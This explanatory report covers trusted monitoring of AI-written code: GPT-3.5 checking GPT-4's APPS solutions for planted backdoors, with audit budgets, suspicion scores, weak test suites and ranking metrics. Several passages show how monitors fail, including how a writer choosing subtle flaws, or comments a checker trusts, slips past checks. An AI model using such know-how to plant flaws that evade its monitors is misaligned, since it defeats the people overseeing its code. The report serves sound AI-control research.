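# A weaker model checking a stronger model's code: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the APPS problems

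## What was tested in 2023, and what are the APPS problems?

Language models can write computer programs faster than people can read them. One way to handle this is to have a second model check every program first, estimate how likely each one is to be faulty, and pass the most suspicious to a person. In 2023 researchers tested this approach using a weaker model as the checker. GPT-3.5 read programs written by its successor, GPT-4, and looked for deliberately inserted flaws. Both models were made by the American company OpenAI, and the programs were solutions to exercises from a public collection called APPS.

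### Writer, checker and human reader

The *writer* is the stronger model, which produces the programs. Researchers call it untrusted because it might act against its instructions. The *checker*, or monitor, is the weaker model, which they call trusted because they think it is unlikely to deceive them. Trust here refers to intent rather than skill, so a trusted checker can still be a poor programmer, as GPT-3.5 often was.

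A *planted flaw*, or backdoor, is a fault that someone puts into a program on purpose, while an honest mistake is a fault that nobody intended. The checker gives each program a *suspicion score* for how likely it is to be flawed, and people read the programs with the highest scores. The share of programs they have time to read is the *audit budget*. With 200 programs and a budget of 5 per cent, people read ten, so the method works only if the flawed programs are among those ten. A checker's *catch rate* is the share of flawed programs that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of sound programs that it flags. Both rates matter because a checker that flagged every program would have a perfect catch rate but wouldn't help people choose which programs to read.

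The weaker model does the checking, even though a better programmer should be better at spotting bad programs, because the stronger model is the one under suspicion. If GPT-4 might deliberately put a flaw into a program, neither its own approval nor that of a second copy is good evidence that the program is safe. People don't have time to read every program themselves. An older, less able model is cheap enough to run on all of them and, its users hope, too limited to scheme. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also linked ability to risk, saying that GPT-4 shares some dangers with smaller models, including buggy code, and that its extra capability creates new ones. Treating GPT-4 as untrusted was still a working assumption, not a finding about the model.

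*AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and Roger, December 2023) used GPT-3.5 with a few human checks as a baseline, which caught some planted flaws but missed subtle ones. This report does not repeat that paper's experimental figures. The evidence below comes from other work on the same models and the same kinds of problem, and most of it concerns unintentional mistakes, which nobody had a reason to hide.

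### The APPS problems

APPS is short for Automated Programming Progress Standard. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), collecting 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. Each problem describes in ordinary language what a program should do, in 293 words on average. The dataset also includes 131,777 test cases and 232,421 solutions by human programmers. The problems are split evenly into a training set and a test set, and those in the test set have an average of 21.2 test cases each.

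The problems fall into three levels, which Hendrycks and colleagues derived from the difficulty ratings on the original sites:

- Introductory: 3,639 problems that a programmer with a year or two of experience can solve without a complicated algorithm, such as counting the vowels in a string.
- Interview: 5,000 problems of the sort that companies set for job candidates, often involving data structures such as trees or graphs.
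- Competition: 1,361 problems at the level of the most advanced school and university contests.

The test set holds 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems. It is therefore harder than the training set, which has only 361 competition problems.

In one of the published examples, the task is to count the stretches of a string of digits that form an even number. A version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote an eight-line program that tries every start and end point and checks whether the number in between is even. The program passed all 18 tests. Its method is correct but would be slow on a long input, because a string of 10,000 digits has about 50 million stretches.

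Grading needs no human judgement. The APPS software runs a program on each test's input and compares the output with the stored answer. Hendrycks and colleagues then compute two scores. The *test case average* is the fraction of tests that the program passes on each problem, averaged over all problems. *Strict accuracy* is the fraction of problems on which the program passes every test. A program that passes 20 of its 21 tests scores 0.95 for that problem on the first measure and 0 on the second. They included the more lenient score because the models of 2021 were so weak that strict accuracy barely differed between them. GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 test problems, and GPT-Neo, the best model in the paper, solved 3.9 per cent of the introductory problems and none at competition level. Strict accuracy is the relevant measure for checking, because a program is wrong even if it fails on only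 one input in a thousand.

### Why a passing program can be wrong

A program is correct if it gives the right output for every input that the problem allows. Twenty-one tests cover 21 of those inputs.

Suppose the exercise is to decide whether a year between 1601 and 2400 is a leap year, and the program is one line, `return year % 4 == 0`, which says yes to every year divisible by 4. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the program is wrong about 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300, and right about the other 794 years. It would pass a test suite made up of 1996, 2000, 2001, 2023 and 2024. The suite does include a year ending in 00, but 2000 is divisible by 400, so the program gets it right despite ignoring the century rule. A suite of 21 years drawn at random would miss all six bad years about 85 per cent of the time, and a suite of 100 would miss them 47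 per cent of the time, though a single test on 1900 would expose the error.

Forgetting the century rule is a common, honest mistake. A reader can't tell from the short, tidy line of code whether the writer forgot the rule or left it out deliberately.

Hendrycks and colleagues knew that some of their test suites were thin. Problems have 21.2 tests on average, but some, mostly from Kattis, have only two, and for some of these the only possible answers are YES and NO, so a guess may pass. They took the problems with two or three tests that GPT-Neo had passed and read the programs by hand. On two-test problems 8 of the 12 passing programs were wrong, and on three-test problems 1 of 6. They calculated a false positive rate of under 1 per cent by dividing the 8 by all 886 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had not really solved. That rate is a reasonable measure of how much undeserved credit a weak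 model receives over a whole benchmark, but the relevant figure for judging whether a passing program is correct is 8 out of 12. Their figures also imply that 890 problems have two tests and 765 have three, together a third of the test set.

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, measured the share of passing programs that are wrong in several collections of problems. AlphaCode was a system for solving contest problems, and its developers needed to know how far they could rely on their own scores. From each collection, they randomly picked 50 problems for which a small version of their model had written a program that passed the tests, and they examined one such program per problem. Besides APPS, they checked HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises that OpenAI's researchers wrote by hand, and their own collection, CodeContests, before and after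 they improved its tests.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, improved | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

On APPS, 30 of the 50 programs that had passed every test (60 per cent) were wrong. The model that wrote them had a billion parameters, small even for 2022, and it produced 10,000 programs for each problem. With that many attempts, some wrong programs will pass a weak test suite, and Li and colleagues note that drawing fewer programs tends to lower the rate. GPT-4 writing one program per problem should do a good deal better. The 60 per cent figure therefore shows that the suites can miss wrong programs, but it can't be used to estimate how many of GPT-4's passing programs were wrong.

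The improvement in the last row came from two steps. Li and colleagues made new tests by altering old inputs, such as by raising or lowering a number or swapping characters in a string, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all produced the same output on it. They also dropped from the evaluation sets any problems that still had too few tests. Almost none of the programs that passed were now wrong, but 46 per cent were still either wrong or, more often, too slow for the contest's time limit.

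Later researchers found that adding tests is not enough. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CODEELO* that contest sites often hide their real tests, which experienced people design to break plausible wrong answers, so public collections use smaller and weaker substitutes. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two faults in these substitutes. Some suites lack the awkward cases, so wrong programs pass. Others contain tests that break the problem's own rules, such as a graph with a loop when the problem says there is none, which can make a correct program fail or a wrong one pass. Even the 2007 world finals of the main university contest included a problem with an invalid test. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the CodeContests suites using one language model to write test generators and another to write programs that reject invalid inputs. On 1.72 million submissions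 already known to be right or wrong, the new suites were more accurate than the old ones, although even the largest fixed version has an average of 98 tests per problem, compared with 101 in the old collection.

A test suite is also a checker, with the same two error rates. Papers on the subject count correct programs as positives, so their "true negative rate" is the catch rate. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that running the generators of Wang and colleagues more times, to get more tests, raised the catch rate to 89.35 per cent, but the larger suites no longer accepted correct programs at a high rate. APPS can fail a correct program that prints a valid answer different from the stored one. According to Quan and colleagues, about 30 per cent of contest problems have more than one right output and need a special judging program, and APPS has none. Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed that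 APPS never fails a correct program, since so many people use the sites its problems come from.

Writing a good test suite takes a lot of work. For *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and the M-A-P group, 67 competitive programmers were hired to write tests until the suites rejected every wrong solution in a collection and accepted every correct one. That result covers only the collected programs, so a separate team of contest medallists also reviewed the suites by hand. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the rebuilt suites of Wang and colleagues and still found about 6,000 submissions with disputed verdicts. It also notes that finding an input that breaks a given program is often no easier than solving the problem, which is relevant to weak checkers.

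All these measurements used programs that were meant to be correct. Nobody deliberately chose faults that the tests would miss, so a suite that rejects 89 per cent of honest mistakes may reject a smaller share of planted flaws. In APPS, "correct" usually means "passed the available tests", so errors in those tests also affect any study that uses them to decide whether a checker was right.

### How far apart were the two models?

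The *capability gap* is how much better the writer is than the checker at the task itself, which here is writing programs. OpenAI published scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In the table below, LeetCode is a site with practice questions for job interviews, and a Codeforces rating is like a chess rating for programming contests.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
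| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

None of these tests is APPS, but APPS took some of its problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, so the scores are a fair guide to how the models would do on it. Across the three LeetCode difficulty levels, GPT-4 solved 55 of 166 problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20.

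GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on LeetCode is widest on the easy questions, at 46 percentage points. It falls to 16 points on the medium questions and 7 on the hard ones, because GPT-4 also fails more often as the questions get harder. These results only partly support OpenAI's statement, on its page introducing GPT-4, that the difference between the models shows once a task is complex enough. Both models' Codeforces ratings are below the 5th percentile of human contestants. If the pattern is the same on APPS, GPT-4 as the writer outperformed GPT-3.5 as the checker most clearly on introductory problems, and neither model could do much at competition level.

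GPT-4 also did better than older models in two small studies. *Evaluating GPT's Programming Capability through CodeWars' Katas* (2023) covers six of the hardest exercises on Codewars, another source of APPS problems. GPT-3.5 failed all six, even after repeated feedback. GPT-4 solved one on its first attempt, which made the testers suspect that the exercise was in its training data. *Unmasking the giant* (2023) reports that GPT-4 did about twice as well on LeetCode questions as an older model, labelled GPT-3 in the paper's charts, and that humans beat both. However, GPT-4 did not win on every task. Even with an average gap of this size, the weaker model may do better on some problems, and on those it could be useful as a checker.

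The suspicion about training data also applies to APPS. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, mentions more than ten public code repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems, and some of those problems are in APPS. A model that has seen a solution can reproduce it without knowing how to work it out. OpenAI ran its tests a second time without the exam questions known to be in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores, which makes this less of a concern for the LeetCode and Codeforces rows.

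These scores are now out of date. By 2025, the leading models solved more than 90 per cent of HumanEval, according to *AetherCode*, and Quan and colleagues had given OpenAI's o1-mini a Codeforces rating of 1578. They calculated the rating by a different method from the one OpenAI used in 2023.

For the 2023 pairing, the models' low absolute scores matter as much as the gap between them. GPT-4 failed two in three LeetCode problems, so it made many unintentional mistakes. OpenAI warned that it could be "confidently wrong" and that it sometimes put security vulnerabilities into its code, as human programmers do. A checker looking for planted flaws has to find them among these ordinary errors, and a high suspicion score may be reasonable for a bad program that has no planted flaw. How well GPT-3.5 wrote programs doesn't show how well it could tell right ones from wrong ones, since recognising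 an error sometimes takes less skill than avoiding it.

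## How well could GPT-3.5 judge whether such programs were right?

In most tests, GPT-3.5 was only a little better than chance at telling right programs from wrong ones, and in some it did worse. Its score also varied a lot depending on how researchers asked the question. The tests used APPS problems or similar exercises, and the wrong programs were models' failed attempts to solve them.

### A test with 1,860 programs

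Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called CodeJudge-Eval to find out whether models that can write code can also judge it. They had 16 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4, each write a program for all 5,000 problems in the APPS test set. They ran each of the resulting 80,000 programs on one test at a time, with a two-second limit per test, and recorded whether it gave the right answer, gave a wrong one, crashed, ran out of time or failed to start because of a syntax error.

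Zhao and colleagues dropped the problems with few tests, because those tests would have mislabeled some programs. They kept introductory problems with more than 20 tests, interview problems with more than 80, and competition problems with more than 40. That left 457 problems: 133 introductory, 178 interview and 146 competition. For each problem, they then kept at most one randomly chosen program per type of result, and removed 134 entries that contained no code.

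Of the 1,860 programs that remained, 1,682 (90 per cent) were wrong and 178 were correct, including 100 written by GPT-4. There were so few correct programs because each problem could contribute at most one, and for 279 of the 457 problems none of the 16 models had written a correct program. The share of wrong programs is probably higher than GPT-4 would produce on its own.

The judge reads the problem and the program, then picks an answer from a list without running anything. The easiest version of this task offers three answers: the program is correct, it fails to start (172 programs), or it starts but fails at least one test (1,510 programs). Harder versions offer six or nine answers and require the judge to identify the types of error. The easiest version is the closest to checking code, because a checker only has to detect that something is wrong.

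### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of programs that a judge puts in the right category. It is a poor guide here because most of the programs start but fail a test, and a judge that always gave this answer would have an accuracy of 81.18 per cent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 84.30 per cent, or 58 more programs out of 1,860.

Zhao and colleagues therefore prefer *macro F1*. For each category, precision is the share of the judge's answers in that category that are right, and recall is the share of the programs in that category that the judge correctly identifies. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so the 178 correct programs count for as much as the 1,510 failing ones. The judge that always answers "starts but fails" has a precision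 of 81 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent in that category, for an F1 of 89.6. Its F1 is zero in the other two categories, so its macro F1 is 29.87.

The table gives the results for the easiest version. For the first two columns of scores, the judge saw no example and had to reply with a single letter. For the last two, it first saw one solved example, either with the answer alone or with the reasoning written out.

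| Judge | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Macro F1, one example | Macro F1, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.76% | 25.65 | – | – |
| Always "starts but fails" | 81.18% | 29.87 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38.06% | 18.68 | 35.62 | 39.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.30% | 38.16 | 52.52 | 39.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.11% | 50.83 | 55.68 | 45.05 |

Without an example, GPT-3.5 had a lower F1 than random choice. Its accuracy means that it misjudged 1,152 programs. Only 350 programs belong to the two small categories, so it must have misjudged at least 800 of the 1,510 programs that start but fail, nearly always by calling them correct or by claiming that they would not start. A checker misses a faulty program only when it calls the program correct, and the scores don't show how many of these errors were misses.

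One solved example nearly doubled GPT-3.5's F1 from 18.68. An example with reasoning brought it level with GPT-4o under the same conditions, partly because that example made GPT-4o worse. Some of GPT-3.5's gain from the reasoning example may be luck. That example showed a program that starts but fails, which is the most common answer in the set, so a model that tended to copy it would have scored higher. The shorter example showed a correct program, so it doesn't have this problem. In the harder versions, GPT-3.5's best scores were 17.72 and 12.52, just above the 15.08 and 10.75 from random choice.

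Zhao and colleagues found that a model often misjudged other models' programs even for problems it could solve itself. The models also did not score higher as judges on easier problems. GPT-3.5's better results on easy LeetCode questions are therefore weak evidence that it would check programs for easy problems well.

These scores are only a rough guide to the 2023 pairing, because the GPT-3.5 version dates from January 2024 and GPT-4 wrote only 185 of the programs, which the published scores combine with everyone else's. Poor verdicts also make a good ranking by suspicion less likely, but they don't rule it out. If a checker rates every sound program 1 out of 10 for suspicion and every flawed one 3, and the threshold for calling a program wrong is 5, it approves them all. Its verdicts are useless, but people who read the most suspicious programs first would still reach every flawed program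 before any sound one.

### Other tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *CodeJudge*, a project separate from CodeJudge-Eval, Tong and Zhang (2024) gave a slightly older GPT-3.5 (November 2023) programs for 100 competition-level APPS problems. When asked directly whether a program was correct, GPT-3.5 was right 40.33 per cent of the time, less often than a coin toss would be. Its accuracy rose to 57 per cent when it first analysed the program step by step against the requirements. The correlation between its verdicts and the programs' actual correctness, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, rose from −0.058 to 0.153.

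GPT-3.5 did better on the short exercises of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in five programming languages. It was right 65 per cent of the time when asked directly and 73 per cent after analysis. On APPS, giving it a correct solution for comparison raised its score after analysis to 68 per cent, but someone who already has a correct solution has little need for the program under review.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) compare the two OpenAI models more fairly in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*. They collected plausible-looking wrong programs, which they call counterfeits. On HumanEval, for example, a counterfeit had to pass at least a tenth of the tests. They mixed the counterfeits with an equal number of correct programs, so guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored about 60 per cent and was much better at recognising correct programs than counterfeits, because it tended to judge any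 program correct. GPT-4 scored about 80 per cent and did not have this bias.

In one example from Gu and colleagues, the task was to check that every opening bracket has a closing bracket after it. The program only counted the brackets, so it would accept `><`. GPT-3.5 approved it because the counts matched. But when GPT-3.5 wrote the program itself, it took their order into account.

Gu and colleagues could do only limited runs with the two OpenAI models, and the programs came from open models such as CodeLlama. Even so, given the 20-point difference, a team that replaces GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 because it thinks GPT-3.5 is less likely to mislead it deliberately gives up much of its ability to spot unintentional errors.

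GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that GPT-4-turbo, a later version, was the best judge of Java and Python functions but still accepted half of the wrong ones as correct.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2024) examines how well ChatGPT judges its own code, including its security. ChatGPT often called its own wrong programs correct and its own vulnerable code safe, and it sometimes contradicted its earlier verdicts. It caught more errors when asked whether it agreed that the code was wrong or vulnerable. Such a leading question may also produce more false alarms, so a higher catch rate alone doesn't show better judgement. ChatGPT also found more vulnerabilities when it wrote a test report first, but the explanations in those reports were mostly incorrect for wrong programs and failed repairs.

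### Explaining a known error

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied how models work out why a program is wrong, which is a separate task from detecting that it is wrong. They used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are closer to the original pairing than the models in the other tests. They drew 300 problems at random from the APPS test set: 60 introductory, 180 interview and 60 competition.

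A model wrote a program, and the software ran it on the tests. If the program failed, the model received the error message, which often included an input that produced the wrong output. The model then explained the fault and wrote a repaired program. Since repairs take computing time, Olausson and colleagues compared this procedure with having the model write more programs from scratch.

GPT-4 gained up to 8 per cent from repairing its own programs. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing overall, and it gained only when it had many first attempts to work from. When GPT-4 explained the faults and GPT-3.5 rewrote the programs, GPT-3.5 did better at every budget than it did with self-repair or fresh attempts. GPT-3.5 could evidently repair a program once it had a good explanation, so much of its difficulty was in diagnosing the faults.

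GPT-4's diagnoses also had faults. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people and collected two human explanations for each of 40 failing programs written by GPT-4. They compared these with two of GPT-4's own explanations for each program by having GPT-4 write 25 repairs from every explanation. The table shows how many repairs passed all the tests.

| Level | GPT-4's explanation | Human explanation |
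|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.64% | 62.21% |
| Interview | 19.33% | 45.67% |
| Competition | 3.67% | 14.67% |
| Overall | 33.30% | 52.60% |

On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People expressed doubt in 7 of their explanations, but GPT-4 never did, so readers couldn't tell from its tone which explanations to distrust. A method that relies on suspicion scores works only if the checker is less sure about some programs than about others.

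The models in this study were told that the program had failed, whereas a checker has to work that out without a failing input. Olausson and colleagues also didn't test the 2023 pairing by having GPT-3.5 explain what was wrong with GPT-4's programs. This is an inference, but if GPT-3.5 struggled to diagnose its own failures with an error message, it would probably have found GPT-4's harder to diagnose without one.

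### How models judge code now

Judging has improved a good deal since then, mostly because newer models reason at length before they answer. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of responses. The judge has to pick the right response from a pair with one right and one wrong, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The problems come from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and date from May 2023 to April 2025. Strong models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the responses, and their mistakes are often subtle. Some pairs are repairs or test cases, but the 2,103 pairs of ordinary programs are the closest match to checking APPS solutions.

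On those pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program 82 per cent of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 79 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest F1 in CodeJudge-Eval a year earlier, was right 58 per cent of the time. Models that don't reason at length all scored below 60 per cent, including several trained specifically as judges.

Reasoning mattered more than size. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, scored 71 per cent, while Meta's Self-Taught evaluator, with 70 billion, scored 57. A small checker can therefore make up for some of its weakness by taking longer over each program. But on the hardest third or so of the pairs, Qwen3-8B did no better than guessing, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62 per cent. Those low scores are partly a result of how Jiang and colleagues defined the hard pairs, as those that most of the top judges got wrong.

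The judges were also influenced by things other than the code itself. Swapping the order of the two programs changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 per cent. Removing the comments lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average, so the judges relied somewhat on what the writer said about its own program. Such comments are useful evidence when the writer is honest, but a checker can't rely on them as much if it has reason to suspect the writer.

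Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-Judge*, measured how reasoning affected models' judgements of programs for 100 competition-level APPS problems. Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, judged 75 and 78 per cent of the programs correctly. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model with 16 billion parameters, got 41 per cent right when asked directly, about the same as GPT-3.5 in Tong and Zhang's test. It reached 80 per cent when Wang, Ji and colleagues had it split the question into smaller checks, follow several lines of reasoning and simulate running the program line by line on sample inputs. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote those inputs and the expected outputs. Its tests alone gave 55 per cent, so most of the gain must have come from the extra reasoning.

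More elaborate instructions can also make a model worse at judging code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged between 52 and 78 per cent of short programs correctly when asked directly. A different prompt raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval from 52 to 85 per cent, but another lowered its score on MBPP, a second collection of short exercises, from 64 to 48 per cent.

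*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports separately how often models reject correct programs and how often they accept wrong ones. GPT-4o rejected 26.2 per cent of correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, 58.5 per cent when it also had to explain the verdict, and 73.2 per cent when it had to propose a repair as well. When it had to explain its verdict but not propose a repair, it accepted none of the wrong programs. At those rates, if 10 of 200 programs were wrong, GPT-4o would flag all 10 along with about 111 of the 190 correct ones. The newer Claude 4.5 also leaned towards rejecting correct code on some collections, though less than GPT-4o did.

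GPT-3.5 approved too many programs in the tests by Gu and colleagues, while GPT-4o rejects too many here. Changing the prompt can make a model switch from one error to the other without making it any better at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

Suspicion scores should avoid the problem, since a ranking doesn't depend on the model's threshold for calling a program wrong. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of one right and one wrong program, having ten reasoning models score each program on its own from 1 to 5. In about half the cases, both programs got the same score. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen series, scored the right program higher in 46 per cent of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7 per cent, and tied on 47 per cent. A finer scale might break some of the ties. The two programs in each pair were also answers to the same problem, whereas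 a checker with 200 programs has to rank solutions to many different problems.

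## How much can a small number of human checks catch?

A suspicion score only determines which programs people read. For people to catch a planted flaw, the flawed program must be among the few they have time to read, and the reader must recognise what is wrong.

### The arithmetic of a small budget

Let *b* be the audit budget, the share of programs that people read. Let *q* be the probability that a flawed program lands in the top share *b* of the ranking, and *h* the probability that a person who reads it recognises the flaw. The catch rate is *q* × *h*. If people picked programs at random instead, they would read any given flawed program with probability *b*, and the catch rate would be *b* × *h*.

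In a hypothetical example, the stronger model writes 1,000 programs, one of which has a planted flaw, and people have time to check 10 of them, or 1 per cent. The weaker model ranks the flawed program among the 10 most suspicious with probability 0.3, and a person who checks it recognises the flaw with probability 0.8. People then catch the flaw 24 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent if they choose the 10 programs at random. The ranking makes the checks 30 times as effective, but about three in four planted flaws still get through.

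People are more likely to catch the writer if it plants several flaws and finding one is enough to expose it. They miss each flaw with probability 0.76, so they miss all of three independent flaws with probability 0.76³, or 0.44, and catch at least one about 56 per cent of the time.

That figure depends heavily on the flaws being independent. Suppose that half of the possible flaws are obvious, with a *q* of 0.55 and an *h* of 0.9, and half are subtle, with a *q* of 0.05 and an *h* of 0.3. The average *q* is still 0.3, but people catch 49.5 per cent of the obvious flaws and 1.5 per cent of the subtle ones. A writer that plants three subtle flaws gets all three past the checks about 96 per cent of the time. The average catch rate over a mix of flaws is therefore a poor estimate of how often people will catch flaws that the writer has chosen.

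Honest mistakes also use up checks. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 programs contain honest mistakes that the tests missed, and that the checker ranks every wrong program above every sound one but can't tell a planted flaw from an honest mistake. The program with the planted flaw is equally likely to be in any of the first 101 places, so 10 checks reach it only about 10 per cent of the time. The checker's *q* is therefore only about 0.1, even though it judges correctness perfectly, far better than GPT-3.5 did in any test.

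### Why only the top of the ranking matters

Researchers often summarise a ranking by its *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed program scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC averages over the whole list, it can mislead when people read only the first 10 programs.

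When people can check only a few programs, the checker with the higher AUC may lead them to fewer flawed ones. For example, two checkers might each rank 1,000 programs, one of them flawed, from most to least suspicious. The first always ranks the flawed program 51st, above 949 of the 999 sound programs. Its AUC is 0.95, but a person who checks the top 10 never reaches the flawed program. The second ranks the flawed program first half the time and in a random place otherwise. Its AUC is only 0.75, but a person who checks the top 10 reaches the flawed program about half the time.

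The problem is familiar in medicine. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) lists among the common criticisms of the AUC that two tests that behave quite differently often have roughly the same value. *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time* (2014) gives a formal version. For each sound item, one can calculate the share of flawed items that score no higher. The AUC depends on the average of these shares, while accuracy at the very top depends on the largest, so one sound program with a very high score is enough to make that accuracy poor. With 10 checks, it takes 10 such programs to keep a flawed one from being checked.

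A team that knows how many programs people can check should compare checkers by counting the flawed programs each one selects for those checks. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows why. Suppose people make *K* checks, *P* programs are flawed, and the checks include *T* of the flawed ones. Then *K* − *T* checks go to sound programs, and *P* − *T* flawed programs go unchecked. If the penalty is *c* for a wasted check and 1 − *c* for a missed flaw, the total penalty is *cK* + (1 − *c*)*P* − *T*. Only *T* depends on the checker, so the checker with the highest *T* is best whatever value the team gives to *c*.

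Training the checker to rank cases may also help. In *A new perspective on classification* (2022), models trained to rank cases gave better results than models trained to classify them when only some of the cases could be processed.

### When many programs share a score

Checkers that give whole-number scores produce ties. If 30 programs share the top score and people can read only 10, each program has a one in three chance of being read. Suppose the flawed program in the earlier example gets the top score with probability 0.3, but 29 others always get it too. Then *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the catch rate falls from 24 to 8 per cent.

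This loss barely affects statistics computed on the whole ranking. *Street-Level AI* (2025), which ranks households by their assessment scores, broke ties at random ten times and found correlations above 0.98 between the resulting orders. With 30 tied programs at the top of a list of 1,000, the correlation would be even closer to 1. But if two people each broke the ties at random and read the top 10 programs, they would have only three or four in common on average.

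Language models tend to use only part of a grading scale. When models graded mathematical solutions from 1 to 10 in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two of the Qwen judges gave scores close to 10 most of the time, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used much more of the range. If people check the lowest-graded programs first, they reach the many programs with a 10 last, and using the grades to find a flawed program among those is no better than picking at random.

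Scores also change from one run to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent score for that response. When most scores fall within a narrow range, a one-point change can move a program far up or down the list.

The same model can often provide a finer score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it gives one, and *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends using the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities, instead of the most likely score. Suppose a checker's most likely suspicion score for each of two programs is 7, with a probability of 60 per cent. If the other 40 per cent is on 9 for the first program and on 2 for the second, the averages are 7.8 and 5.0, which breaks the tie.

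Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach at Meta in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. They thought asking a model for a numerical risk score was unreliable because the model has no common standard across examples. Instead, they trained it to answer 1 for a risky code change and 0 for a safe one, and used the probability of a 1 as the score.

### How well do rankings of code changes work?

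Software companies have long had too few people to review code, and the shortage is getting worse. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from GitHub, the largest host of shared code, which recorded about one billion code changes in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026. Researchers have developed methods, called *effort-aware defect prediction*, for choosing which changes to inspect. Nearly all the faults they look for are honest mistakes.

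Kamei and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, studied six open-source and five commercial projects. Their models predicted with an average accuracy of 68 per cent whether a change would cause a defect, and identified 64 per cent of the changes that did. But with only 20 per cent of the effort needed to inspect every change, reviewers would reach 35 per cent of the defective changes, less than twice as many as with random inspection.

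The 20 per cent budget became a convention in the field, partly because earlier studies had found about 80 per cent of defects in about 20 per cent of files. In *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017), Fu and Menzies note that there is "nothing magical" about that figure.

Kamei and colleagues measured effort by the number of changed lines, and this choice affects which method looks best. A later method, which used no training data and put changes to the smallest files first, reached more defective changes for the same number of lines. But Huang, Xia and Lo (2018), in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, found that developers using it would have to inspect two to three times as many separate changes, and that many of those at the top of the list were false alarms. They warn that developers lose patience with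 a tool if its first few suggestions are all wrong.

Huang and colleagues' own method first predicts which changes are defective, then ranks those by risk per changed line. It found 47 to 108 per cent more defective changes than the 2013 model, with about the same number of changes inspected. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) cites a later study in which this method also performed best in industry. APPS solutions are short, so the number of programs checked is a reasonable measure of effort.

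The Meta study used smaller budgets. Abreu and colleagues tested their models on 181,052 code changes from 2023, of which 305 (0.17 per cent) had caused a severe fault for users. The table shows how many of those 305 each method would have held back, depending on the share of all changes that Meta held back.

| Method | 5% held back | 10% held back | 50% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
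| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, trained on past faults | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, before that training | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, trained on past faults | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

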